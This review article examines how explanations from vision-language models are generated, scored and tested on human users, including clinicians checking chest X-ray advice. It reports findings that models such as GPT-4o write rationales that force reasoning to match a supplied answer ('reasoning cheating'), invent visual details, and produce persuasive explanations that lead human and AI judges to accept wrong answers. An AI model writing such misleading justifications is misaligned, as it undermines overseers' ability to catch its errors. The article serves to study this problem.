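Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Accountable Textual-Visual Chat Learns to Reject Human Instructions in Image Re-creation*, trained a model to explain its refusals. A user provides a picture and asks for a change, such as swapping the positions of two objects, and the model outputs either the new picture or a refusal with a reason. Most of the training data consist of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, with about ten instructions per scene. About six of the ten can be carried out, two mention an object that isn't in the scene, and two break a rule the researchers invented, such as a ban on putting a sphere under another object. A smaller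 dataset uses photos of fruit.

As with the CLEVR-X explanations, a program knows what is in each drawn scene and can work out the correct reason. For the fruit photos, people enter the objects in a labelling tool, which then writes the reason. Zhang and Liu could therefore score the decision to refuse separately from the reason for it:

| Type of instruction | Correct type of refusal | Correct refusal and reason |
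|---|---|---|
| Forbidden (drawn scenes) | 99.7% | 58.2% |
| Object missing (drawn scenes) | 49.4% | 46.5% |
| Object missing (fruit photos) | 77.2% | 25.0% |

The model could recognize a forbidden instruction from its wording, without using the picture. To give the full reason, it also had to say whether any of the objects were missing, and it often got this wrong. With the fruit photos, about two-thirds of the correct refusals came with a wrong reason, so a reviewer who overturned every refusal with a wrong reason would overturn most of the correct ones.

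### Writers that receive the image

By 2025, researchers could use models that accept images directly, such as GPT-4o, but some still had good reasons to work from text. *Vision-R1* (2025) takes its examples of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that accepts only text. When given plain image descriptions, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned incorrectly about many of the questions, because the model describing the images had no information about which details would matter. *Vision-Speech Models* (2025) also builds its dialogues from captions, and treats those based on human captions as higher quality because machine-written captions tend to contain more invented details.

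In several newer dialogue datasets, the model that writes the dialogue sees the image. GPT-4o generated the 310,000 dialogues in *MMCR* (2025), which have up to eight turns and can involve several images. For *MultiVerse* (2025), GPT-4o invented a character with a goal for each image, then wrote a four-turn conversation between that character and an AI assistant. Not all of these dialogues come with separate explanations, but for *UnifiedVisual* (2025), GPT-4o was given an image and a question and wrote a rationale.

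A writer that sees the image directly avoids the step that turned the goat into a bear, but it can still misread the image. The image may also be unrelated to the conversation. *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) presents conversations in which GPT-4 plays a client and GPT-4 Vision plays a therapist who receives a photo of the client's face. The researchers randomly matched the faces with the clients' troubling thoughts. If the therapist explains a thought by pointing to the client's expression, it may describe the expression correctly, but the link between the expression and the thought is made up.

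### Writing backwards from the answer

In many newer datasets, the model that writes the explanations is given the correct answer along with the image, as VQA-X's human workers were. The model may then justify an answer that it could not have reached itself.

In *MMAT-1M*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write rationales for about a million existing question-answer pairs. GPT-4o could use other tools to read text in the image, find objects or search the web. Some rationales skipped steps. In others, the reasoning didn't lead to the answer, but GPT-4o forced the two to match, "creating an illusion of correctness". Gao and colleagues call this reasoning cheating.

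Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each rationale supported its answer and add a correction, or reflection, if it didn't. The dataset contains about 57,600 reflections, including those that fill in missing steps. They evaluated every sample for qualities such as accuracy and fit with the image, and rated over 89% as high-quality reasoning. But GPT-4o reviewed its own work in the correction step, so it may have missed the same visual details twice.

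It is still common to give a model the correct answer before it writes an explanation. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) uses 100,000 training rationales written by a Qwen-VL model that was given the correct label. *Genesis* (2026) instructs Gemini 3.1 Pro that its reasoning "must lead to the supplied final answer". A separate VLM answers four yes/no questions about the image, including whether it is readable and whether it could be a real photograph, but none of the questions cover the reasoning.

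A model trained on such data may write its reasoning before its answer, as a chain of thought. But in its training examples the answer came first, so the order of the text gives a false impression of how it was written.

### What the newer checks can catch

Because the supplied answer is correct, checking the final answer is a weak test of the reasoning. *DRT* (2026) makes this point about its own training data. It checks the reasoning from three perspectives to remove quantities that the writer guessed from the image and then treated as known, and conditions or intermediate values that the writer invented to fill gaps in the argument.

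Known object locations allow a more mechanical check. For *VisReason*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 models write reasoning for 489,000 examples in which the model narrows its focus to one part of the image. In the main dataset, each step includes a scene description, a box around a region and a short rationale. Software adjusts the box so that it contains the area where the evidence is known to be, and zooming stops once the box is no more than twice the size of that area, or after three rounds. The box will usually be in the right place, but the text about its contents can still be wrong. Because the software moves the box towards a known area, the steps don't record how a model would have searched on its own.

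Training on reasoning linked to image regions also seems to improve a model's text more than its ability to locate the right regions. After training on *VG-CoT* (2026), the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model scored 83.4 out of 100 for its rationales, up from 72.2. But the boxes it drew to mark image regions averaged only 44.5 out of 100 for accuracy under a lenient standard and 27.6 under a strict one. A person who used these boxes to check the text would often look in the wrong place.

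Some researchers use other models as judges. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) marks the image region that supports a concept such as a color, an object or an action. Where no suitable marking existed, software proposed several, and three VLMs voted on them. A marking stayed in the dataset only if at least two VLMs chose it. Three people then evaluated 500 of the results to test the VLMs' judgments. About 83% of the ratings were positive and 13% negative. When people disagreed with the VLMs, the VLMs had rejected a good marking slightly more often than they had accepted a bad one.

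A second model can also rewrite the text. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) instructs a model to compare a response with the image and an approximate ideal answer, and to change the response as little as possible. The rewrite may remove an object that isn't in the image, but the ideal answer may itself be wrong, a risk stated in the instructions.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a GPT model reviewed machine-written rationales about whether an image conveys a particular message. Unsupported inferences and leaps of logic made up 38% to 40% of the errors it identified, while invented visual details made up 18% to 22%. A check that only compares objects in the text with objects in the image would therefore miss many of the errors. In one example, the revised rationale added visual cues but supported the same label. The added cues give a checker more to verify, but they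 also make the rationale more persuasive.

People still check some of the data, but usually only a small part. In *YANAMI*, Wang, Nong and colleagues (2026) generated 400,000 dialogues about creating, editing and reasoning about images, with more than 2 million images. Their pipeline automatically checked the dialogues for logical errors and mismatches between images and text, then corrected and regenerated those that failed. Annotators with graduate-level scientific training reviewed all 400 dialogues in the accompanying benchmark, but the training set is a thousand times larger. People also reviewed the conversations in *MultiVerse*, but they removed a conversation for incorrectness only if a reply was clearly wrong or misleading.

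Human inspection also has limits, even when the inspector can see the image. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), seven volunteers checked individual claims from machine-written captions. They judged that the image contradicted 2 of 47 claims from one existing model and 1 of 20 from another, but they were uncertain about many more (21% and 25%, respectively).

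People checking a model's answers can use sources other than its explanation. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), annotators looking for false statements in conversations received the image, reference captions, and a list of objects with their locations. Because these aids don't come from the model's response, they can conflict with its false statements.

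## How is the quality of an explanation scored?

Researchers score explanations by comparing them with human-written ones, asking people to rate them, testing how well they support the answer, or checking their claims against the image. We can compare these methods using a photo of a bus at a red light and the question "Can the bus go?" The right answer is "no", and a person's explanation is "the bus has to wait because the light ahead is red".

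### Overlap with a reference text

The oldest automatic scores compare a model's explanation with a human one, called the reference. BLEU-4 measures how many of the model's one- to four-word sequences also appear in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model writes "the bus has to wait because the light ahead is green". Ten of its 11 words match the reference, as do 9 of its 10 two-word sequences, 8 of its 9 three-word sequences and 7 of its 8 four-word sequences. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of these shares:

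(10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.89

ROUGE-L is 10/11, or about 0.91. Both scores are high, but the explanation is false and no longer supports the answer. The explanation "there's a stop signal in front of it" would have been correct, but it would have scored 0 on both because it shares no words with the reference.

BERTScore is meant to fix the second problem. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text. This gives paraphrases some credit, but it can make the first problem worse, since "red" and "green" appear in similar contexts and so they get similar numbers. If their similarity were 0.8 and the other ten words matched perfectly, the false explanation would score 0.98.

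Overlap scores are also misleading when the model's answer is wrong. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that the reference explanation defends the correct answer. A model that gives a wrong answer therefore scores higher if its explanation supports the correct answer instead of its own.

### Asking people to rate explanations

*e-ViL* set out a standard procedure for people to rate explanations. Online workers first answer the question about the image, and the researchers discard the ratings of those who get it wrong. The workers then see a model's explanation and a human one, without being told which is which, and answer this question about each: "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" The options are yes (1 point), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) and no (0). Three workers rate each explanation,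 and the researchers average their scores.

The explanation score, S_E, is the average over a sample of 300 questions that the model answered correctly. The overall score combines it with the model's accuracy on the task, S_T:

S_O = S_T × S_E

Including accuracy in the overall score stops a model from doing well by writing a few good explanations while getting most answers wrong. On VQA-X, the model that received only a list of detected objects had a higher explanation score than the system by Park and colleagues (67.1 versus 65.4 out of 100). But it was less accurate (68.6 versus 76.4), so its overall score was lower (46.0 versus 49.9).

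The formula treats an explanation as worthless if the answer is wrong. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it leaves out the explanations that matter most to an auditor. Raters scored only the models' explanations for right answers, and they still said about a fifth were untrue to the image. The benchmark therefore can't show whether such errors are more common when the answer is wrong.

The ratings also provide a test of the overlap scores. The table shows the rank correlations between three of them and human ratings of 3,566 explanations:

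| Score | All data | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR (film scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

BERTScore had the highest overall correlation of the ten scores tested, but the correlation was still weak. All three did best on VQA-X, where explanations are short and simple. They did worst on VCR, where explanations are more speculative and there are more ways to write a good one.

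### Support for the answer

Another approach needs no reference text when scoring an explanation. A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its answers, so a good explanation should make its answer easier to predict. The trouble is that an explanation can do this just by stating the answer. Hase and colleagues therefore designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), using a language model as the observer. For each question, the observer predicts the model's answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. LAS is then

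LAS = ½ (G₀ + G₁)

where G₀ is the average gain in the observer's accuracy from adding the explanation to the question, among explanations that don't leak, and G₁ is the same gain among those that do.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. The observer correctly predicts 60 of those 80 answers from the question alone and all 80 with the explanation, a gain of 25 points. For the other 20, it correctly predicts 12 answers from the question alone but only 10 with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. LAS averages these two changes to get 7.5, giving both groups equal weight even though more explanations leak. Without this adjustment, the gain across all 100 would be 18 points.

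Hase and colleagues estimated that 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI also leak. They found no correlation between LAS and BLEU. On the SNLI text task, two models had almost the same BLEU score (19.5 and 19.4 out of 100), but one model's explanations tended to mislead the observer (a LAS of −15.8) and the other's helped it slightly (4.3).

Three of the researchers checked their automatic observer by playing its role for 600 examples. Their results correlated moderately with the observer's on leakage (0.53) and weakly on the gain from each explanation (0.29). Crowd workers' quality ratings correlated poorly with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

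REV, a measure introduced by Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) in *REV*, focuses on whether the explanation adds anything new. It starts with an empty explanation, b, which only combines the question and answer into a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One language model predicts the answer y from b alone, and another predicts it from b and the real explanation r:

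REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

If the explanation raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is about 0.59 (using natural logarithms). A score near zero means the explanation adds nothing useful, and a negative score means it lowers the answer's probability.

For 230 commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters did, while LAS did not. But REV doesn't check facts, and it can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer. When Chen and colleagues used it to score chains of thought from two language models, the averages were similar (0.92 and 0.99), although the first model answered 77% of the questions correctly and the second only 59%. Within each model, chains of thought that led to right and wrong answers also had similar scores.

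VERA, from *Vera* (2023), is a language model that estimates how plausible a statement is according to common sense. Its training data include general facts and everyday questions about physical and social situations. It can flag an explanation that says buses go when the light is red. But it does not receive the image, so it would probably give a higher plausibility score to a person on a surfboard than to a dog on one, even if the photo shows the dog.

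### Checking claims against the image

None of the automatic scores so far uses the image. FaithScore, introduced by Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) in *FaithScore*, does. Despite its name, it measures visual grounding, not faithfulness. It has three steps:

1. ChatGPT separates the parts of a response that describe the image from those that interpret it or add background knowledge.
2. ChatGPT splits the descriptive parts into atomic claims, each about a single object, color, count, relationship or other detail.
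3. A VLM, called the verifier, decides whether the image supports each claim.

The score is the share of claims that the image supports. The false bus explanation might produce four claims: there is a bus, there is a traffic light, the light is ahead of the bus, and the light is green. Three are true, so the score is 0.75. This is lower than its overlap scores, and a checker can see which claim is false. But all claims have equal weight, so adding six true details about the street would raise the score to 0.9 even though the only claim that matters would still be false.

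Jing and colleagues acknowledge that FaithScore does not penalize omissions, and they suggest reporting average response length alongside it. FaithScore also does not assess the reasoning that connects the details to the answer. It would therefore miss weak justification, which raters in *e-ViL* reported more often than errors about the image.

Jing and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between FaithScore and human judgments, compared with −0.02 for BLEU-4 and −0.09 for ROUGE-L. The comparison gives FaithScore an advantage because the human score was based on the share of claims that annotators marked as false. It still shows that overlap scores are almost useless for finding invented details.

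The verifier makes mistakes too. The best one Jing and colleagues tested judged about 85% of claims correctly. If its errors were independent and equally common for true and false claims, an explanation with ten true claims would have a 20% chance of passing every check (0.85¹⁰). At 95% accuracy, the chance would be 60%.

Newer verifiers are close to that level. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), the best of four VLMs matched a human annotator on 93.0% of 1,810 yes/no questions about AI-generated images. In *KnowVis* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on 94.5% of individual questions about generated images, but only 88.1% of whole cases. A second run of the same model matched them on 91.7% of individual questions, so a score may change even if the explanation and image do not.

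He and colleagues use a similar method for their Visual Fidelity score. Experts judged 95% of the verifier's answers correct. In a separate sample of 100 explanations, however, the score agreed only moderately with the experts' overall verdicts on grounding (a kappa of about 0.5). The two experts agreed more with each other (0.68).

### Using a model as the judge

A simpler method is to ask a VLM whether a whole response is good. How well these judges agree with people depends heavily on the task. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), judges picked the better of two responses, and the best models then available were right only 72% of the time. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025), models judged explanations of whether an image was AI-generated, and none matched human preferences more than 90% of the time.

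*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-5-mini's judgments and human assessments of 250 responses. Most disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or from GPT-5-mini being too lenient.

A judge can agree with people without using the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the images from a benchmark where judges choose between two answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, and their accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when that answer was wrong. The same models could often answer the question correctly when asked it directly.

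Explanations can also make a judge more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 VLMs the same answers with and without explanations. The judges had the image but no reference answer. On average:

| | No explanation | Post-hoc explanation | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
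| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The judges accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. To find out whether they had become any better at telling the two apart, Cai and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

Here W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A judge has a d′ of zero if it rejects the same share of right and wrong answers. Explanations caused no clear change in average d′, so they mainly made the judges more willing to accept answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so it reflected little of the increase in wrong answers accepted.

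Generic text that only sounded like an explanation did not have this effect, which suggests that the judges were responding to specific arguments for the answer. Some judges did not show the effect at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without explanations and 67.7% with post-hoc ones. Anyone who uses a model to score explanations should therefore test that model on wrong answers with convincing explanations. Checking claims one at a time may also help, because the verifier doesn't need to see the argument they support.

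### Which property each score captures

| Score | Closest property |
|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore | Plausibility, but only through resemblance to human text |
| *e-ViL* rating | Plausibility to someone who sees the image, which partly reflects visual grounding |
| LAS | How well the explanation supports the model's answer, which is necessary for some kinds of faithfulness but doesn't establish it |
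| REV | Plausibility, through new information that supports the answer |
| VERA | Factual correctness, but only as far as common sense can judge it |
| FaithScore | Visual grounding |

A model judge may capture any of these, depending on its instructions and biases.

He et al. tested whether scores like these differ between explanations for right and wrong answers, using three VLMs and 500 questions from each of three datasets. They used VERA and simplified versions of simulatability and REV, all on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, explanations for right answers scored 0.100 higher on simulatability than those for wrong answers, but only 0.011 higher on VERA and 0.004 on the REV-like measure. The mistaken "noon" explanation for the clock photo scored 0.98, 0.88 and 1.00 respectively.

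Even a score that separates right answers from wrong ones would not show that an explanation helps people find more errors, because they may not notice what the score detects.

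## Do explanations help people who can see the image?

Experiments with people can test this more directly than scores can. But in the earlier experiments, most of what the researchers called explanations were heat maps and charts, not text.

### Predicting when a model will fail

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a visual question answering model. Each worker saw 100 images, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some workers got immediate feedback on what the model had done. The last 50 were a test without feedback.

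| | Predicted right or wrong | Predicted the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common result for the task or question | 58% | 31% |
| Workers without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| Workers with feedback on 50 images | 76% | 51% |

Feedback helped because the model's answers followed patterns. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, and it estimated the number of people from the rough layout of the scene.

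Some workers also saw one of three visual aids: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), an attention map, or a saliency map. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback.

The bar chart may have contained too little information. Software that used the model's probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers predicted its failures with 81% accuracy, but software that used only the top five was 61% accurate, slightly worse than workers with no help. Saliency maps were more informative. Software that combined them with the question was 73% accurate, though it had learned from far more than 50 examples. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in the visual aids.

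Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, got a more positive result. Their 90 participants also predicted whether a model would answer correctly, and after each prediction they saw the right answer and the model's top five. A control group of 15 had no other help. The other five groups, also of 15, alternated between blocks of questions with and without explanations:

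- One group saw attention maps.
- One saw attention maps and could redraw them to try to change the model's answer.
- One saw maps that highlighted whole objects.
- One saw boxes around objects, a diagram of how the objects were related, and text.
- One saw all the types of explanation.

The text came from descriptions that people had already written of parts of the photo. Software found the parts with the most attention, retrieved their descriptions, and chose the ones most relevant to the answer. Because people wrote them, these descriptions were much less likely than text from a VLM to contain invented details. Participants could take descriptions of the wrong part of the photo as a warning that the model was about to fail.

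Participants given explanations predicted the model's failures significantly better than the control group did. When the model was right, the difference was not significant. This is close to what an auditor needs, which is to catch more errors without rejecting more right answers. But the groups were small, and Alipour and colleagues used a statistical test that assumes every prediction is independent, even though the average participant made between 56 and 275 predictions, depending on the group.

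Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong. Although explanations helped people predict failures on average, the ones that seemed most helpful tended to mislead them.

More information didn't always help either. The group that saw every type of explanation did no better than the others, and some of its members later said there was too much to take in or the explanations conflicted. The group that could redraw the attention maps was more confident but less accurate than the other groups that saw explanations.

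### Learning what a model is good at

A checker with limited time might also want to know which kinds of answer to examine most closely. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested whether attention maps help people learn this. Forty participants each saw a model answer 100 questions about actions, attributes, objects and counts. After every four questions, they ranked the question types by how well the model handled them. Everyone saw the model's top answers and its confidence in them, and half also saw attention maps, but nobody saw explanatory text.

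The researchers tested two models and measured the correlation between participants' final rankings and each model's real strengths, where 1 is a perfect match. For the simpler model, the correlation was 0.76 without maps and 0.81 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. For the more advanced model, it was 0.61 without maps and 0.92 with them.

The second result is impressive, but part of the difference comes from the low score of the group without maps. The four types ranked in the same order for both models, with actions best and counting worst, so the rankings should have been about equally easy to learn. With only ten people in each group, the low score may partly reflect who happened to be in the group without maps. The test also covers only general knowledge of the model. A checker who knows that the model counts badly can look closely at its counts, but still won't know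 which ones are wrong.

### Heat maps that mean nothing

Neither of these studies tested whether people notice when an explanation is bad. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, did so in a randomized trial with 1,058 participants, who guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most participants also saw a model's guess. Some of these saw a saliency map too, which could be one of three kinds:

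- **Real.** This map came from the model that made the guess, and mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, the mouth and the nose.
- **Spurious.** This one came from a different model, whose training photos had backgrounds with a brightness that depended on the person's age. It often marked the background as well as the face.
- **Random.** Software placed blobs near the edge of the photo without using its contents.

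The guesses always came from the same model, so any difference between the groups with maps would have to come from the maps.

| What participants saw | Average error (years) | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 | |
| Photo and model's guess | 8.4 | |
| With real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| With spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| With random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's guess made participants more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Describing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat reduced the average error to 8.0 years, the same as with the real maps. Participants rated even the random maps as fairly reasonable and easy to understand.

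Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close participants' guesses were to the model's. The maps had no significant effect on this distance, even when the model was inaccurate. The trial had a good chance of detecting a one-year difference in error, but it doesn't rule out moderate effects on trust. The results are compatible with random maps moving people's guesses almost a year and a half further from the model's.

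Ignoring a bad map was also reasonable in this experiment, because the ages came from a good model and the random maps were unrelated to them. One participant noticed that the model seemed poor at finding faces, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". In real use, though, a map that highlights the wall behind someone might be the only visible sign that a model relies on the wrong thing, and most participants did not treat such maps as a serious warning.

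### Models that received no color

Sieker and colleagues tested written explanations from the system by Park and colleagues and two newer models, NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX. All three were trained on examples from VQA-X or CLEVR-X to explain their answers. The models received images in color and in greyscale. To make sure that missing color caused the errors, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly with color and incorrectly without it.

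The 160 participants saw every image in color and did not know that the models had received some in grayscale. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations. Each participant judged 32 answers, for a total of 5,120 judgments. They marked whether each answer was correct and rated from 1 to 5 whether the AI recognized colors, shapes and materials, understood the scene, and was competent overall.

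If the explanations had revealed the defect, people who read them should have rated the models' color recognition no higher than people who saw only the answers. The table shows ratings of the greyscale answers, which were all wrong, averaged over the models and datasets:

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes colors | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognizes shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
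| Recognizes materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Every rating was higher with explanations, including the one for color. The median competence rating was 2 with explanations and 1 without. The color rating rose slightly less than those for shapes and materials, so participants may have picked up a hint of the defect from the explanations. But participants who saw only the answers also rated color recognition below the other three abilities.

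The explanations hid the defect because they still used color words, which gave participants no clue to it when the colors matched the photo. In the green-trees example mentioned earlier, NLX-GPT was asked about the season. It answered "summer" with the color photo but "fall" with the greyscale one, explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry. Sieker and colleagues suggest that the models filled in colors from the question or the general context. Trees are usually green, and 59 of the 64 CLEVR-X questions contained a color word that a model could repeat.

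But this doesn't fully account for the higher ratings. Participants also rated how consistent each explanation was with the image, and the median for greyscale answers was 1, the lowest possible. They could tell that most of the explanations were wrong, but still rated the models as more competent than the other group did. They found the explanations fluent, with a median rating of 4, which may have made the models seem more capable.

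People can rate a model as competent without believing its answer, and the explanations did not make participants believe more wrong answers. Participants marked 7.7% of wrong answers as correct without explanations and 6.7% with them. For right answers, the figures were 88% and 92%. Sieker and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on these judgments. Most of the errors were obvious from the image, so the explanations could add little.

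On average, participants rated the system's competence slightly lower for right answers with explanations (4.3) than without (4.5), mostly because they gave lower ratings when they saw the explanations from Park and colleagues' system. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs. With explanations, the difference in perceived competence between right and wrong answers shrank from 2.8 points to 2.2. The explanations therefore made a failing model harder to distinguish from a working one, even though people could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

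The defect barely affected BERTScore, an automatic metric, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for explanations of color images and from 0.70 to 0.74 for greyscale ones. Participants' ratings, however, fell from near the top of the scale to near the bottom.

### Why the results differ

Explanations helped most clearly when people predicted a model's behavior before seeing its answer. In that setting, an explanation can hint at the answer. For example, if the question is about a sofa and the map highlights a dog, the model will probably fail. An auditor already has the answer, so such hints may help less.

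That can't be the only reason, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had people predict failures and found no benefit. Their workers saw the same question 100 times, so they could do well by learning the model's habits, which a map of one image doesn't show. Alipour and colleagues ran a similar experiment but varied the questions and excluded yes/no and counting questions, so knowing the model's habits was probably less useful. Some of their participants also saw text and boxes based on human annotations, but these weren't essential, because the groups that saw only maps improved too.

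Explanations also have less room to help when people already do well without them. In the greyscale study, people who saw only the answers already rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Guessing ages is much harder, but marking the eyes and wrinkles on a face doesn't show people what age those features suggest. Some participants reported looking at the marked areas, but they couldn't use them to improve their guesses.

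The choice of outcome can change the conclusion of even a single study. Sieker and colleagues asked people about competence as well as whether each answer was correct. Explanations made no clear difference to judgments of correctness, but someone who saw only the competence results could easily have assumed that explanations led people to accept more wrong answers.

### Newer models

The models in these studies are old. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one that could only choose from 1,000 fixed answers, and NLX-GPT generates text with a compressed version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Current VLMs make fewer mistakes and write much more detailed explanations. A current model might simply mention that a greyscale photo is in black and white, but nobody seems to have repeated the greyscale experiment with one. A 2025 study by He and colleagues tested explanations from newer VLMs,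 but its participants could not see the images.

The closest recent equivalent is the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1 gave the advice and wrote the explanations. Participants saw the photographs and specifications for themselves. The researchers varied the explanations independently of the separate photo and specification assessments, so the effect of explanations can be measured on its own:

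| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Participants accepted right advice significantly more often with explanations. They also rejected wrong advice less often, but that change was not statistically significant. Overall, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. Calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates, d′, a measure of how well people separate right from wrong, was about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them. Both values are low, and the study found no reliable evidence that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. As with the separate assessments, the gain could therefore come simply from participants agreeing with the AI more often. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI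 had reached its advice but gave participants no new evidence about the car.

Unlike the participants who predicted models' failures, the people judging cars never found out whether the advice was right, so they had no chance to learn what an explanation for bad advice looks like.

AI judges can be easier to mislead than the people in the greyscale study. In Cai and colleagues' study, 14 AI judges answered some easy questions correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of wrong answers to these questions when the answers came without explanations, but only 77% when they came with persuasive arguments. This doesn't show that people are better at resisting such arguments, because a recent model wrote these to be persuasive, whereas the explanations in the greyscale study came from weaker models and often clearly contradicted the image.

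The benefit of written explanations may also depend on whether the evidence is in the text. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares several kinds of AI support and finds that the best one varies by task. Explanations written by language models did best on logical reasoning problems stated in words, where a reader can check the argument without interpreting an image.

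## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong reading?

A wrong reading of a chest X-ray often isn't obvious even to a doctor, unlike most of the errors in the greyscale study, so an explanation can do more to help or mislead. The results of two large experiments with clinicians seem to conflict. In one, clinicians were worse at catching wrong AI advice when it came with text than with a heat map. In the other, radiologists who read the AI's reasoning made more correct diagnoses.

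### Text, heat maps or both

Kayser and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to each check an AI's advice on 80 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, participants saw background on the patient and one finding the AI suggested, such as pneumonia. They then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Three radiologists had judged the advice beforehand, and the researchers chose cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

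Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a text explanation, or both. They believed each condition used a different AI, but the same classifier gave all the advice. For the text, a model the researchers had trained on MIMIC-NLE predicted the finding, then wrote a post-hoc explanation of one or two sentences describing evidence for it.

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and a map, and 6.2 points lower than with a map alone. Participants also agreed with the AI more often when they had only text (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other conditions).

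Kayser and colleagues conclude that text explanations lead to over-reliance, based mostly on a comparison with maps. Text was most clearly harmful relative to no explanation when the AI's advice was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate. In those cases, text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI.

### Accurate explanations for wrong advice

The radiologists also rated how correct each explanation was. When they judged a finding to be wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed out X-ray features that would be relevant to that finding, so the explanation could still score well.

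Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half. Combining this with whether the advice was right gives four types:

| Type | Advice | Explanation | Example | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | The AI suggested collapsed lung tissue | The poor explanations helped clinicians notice the error |
| Confusing | Right | Less correct | The AI identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) | Clinicians did worse than with no explanation |
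| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | The AI suggested bleeding in the lung | Explanations led clinicians to agree with the error |
| Convincing | Right | More correct | The AI identified pneumonia | Clinicians were very accurate, especially with text |

Explanations were most useful when the explanation and the advice were both wrong or both right, as in the revealing and convincing cases. In these cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both text and a map than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. In the confusing and misleading cases, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Some of the study's effects were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and maps in the matching cases remained significant.

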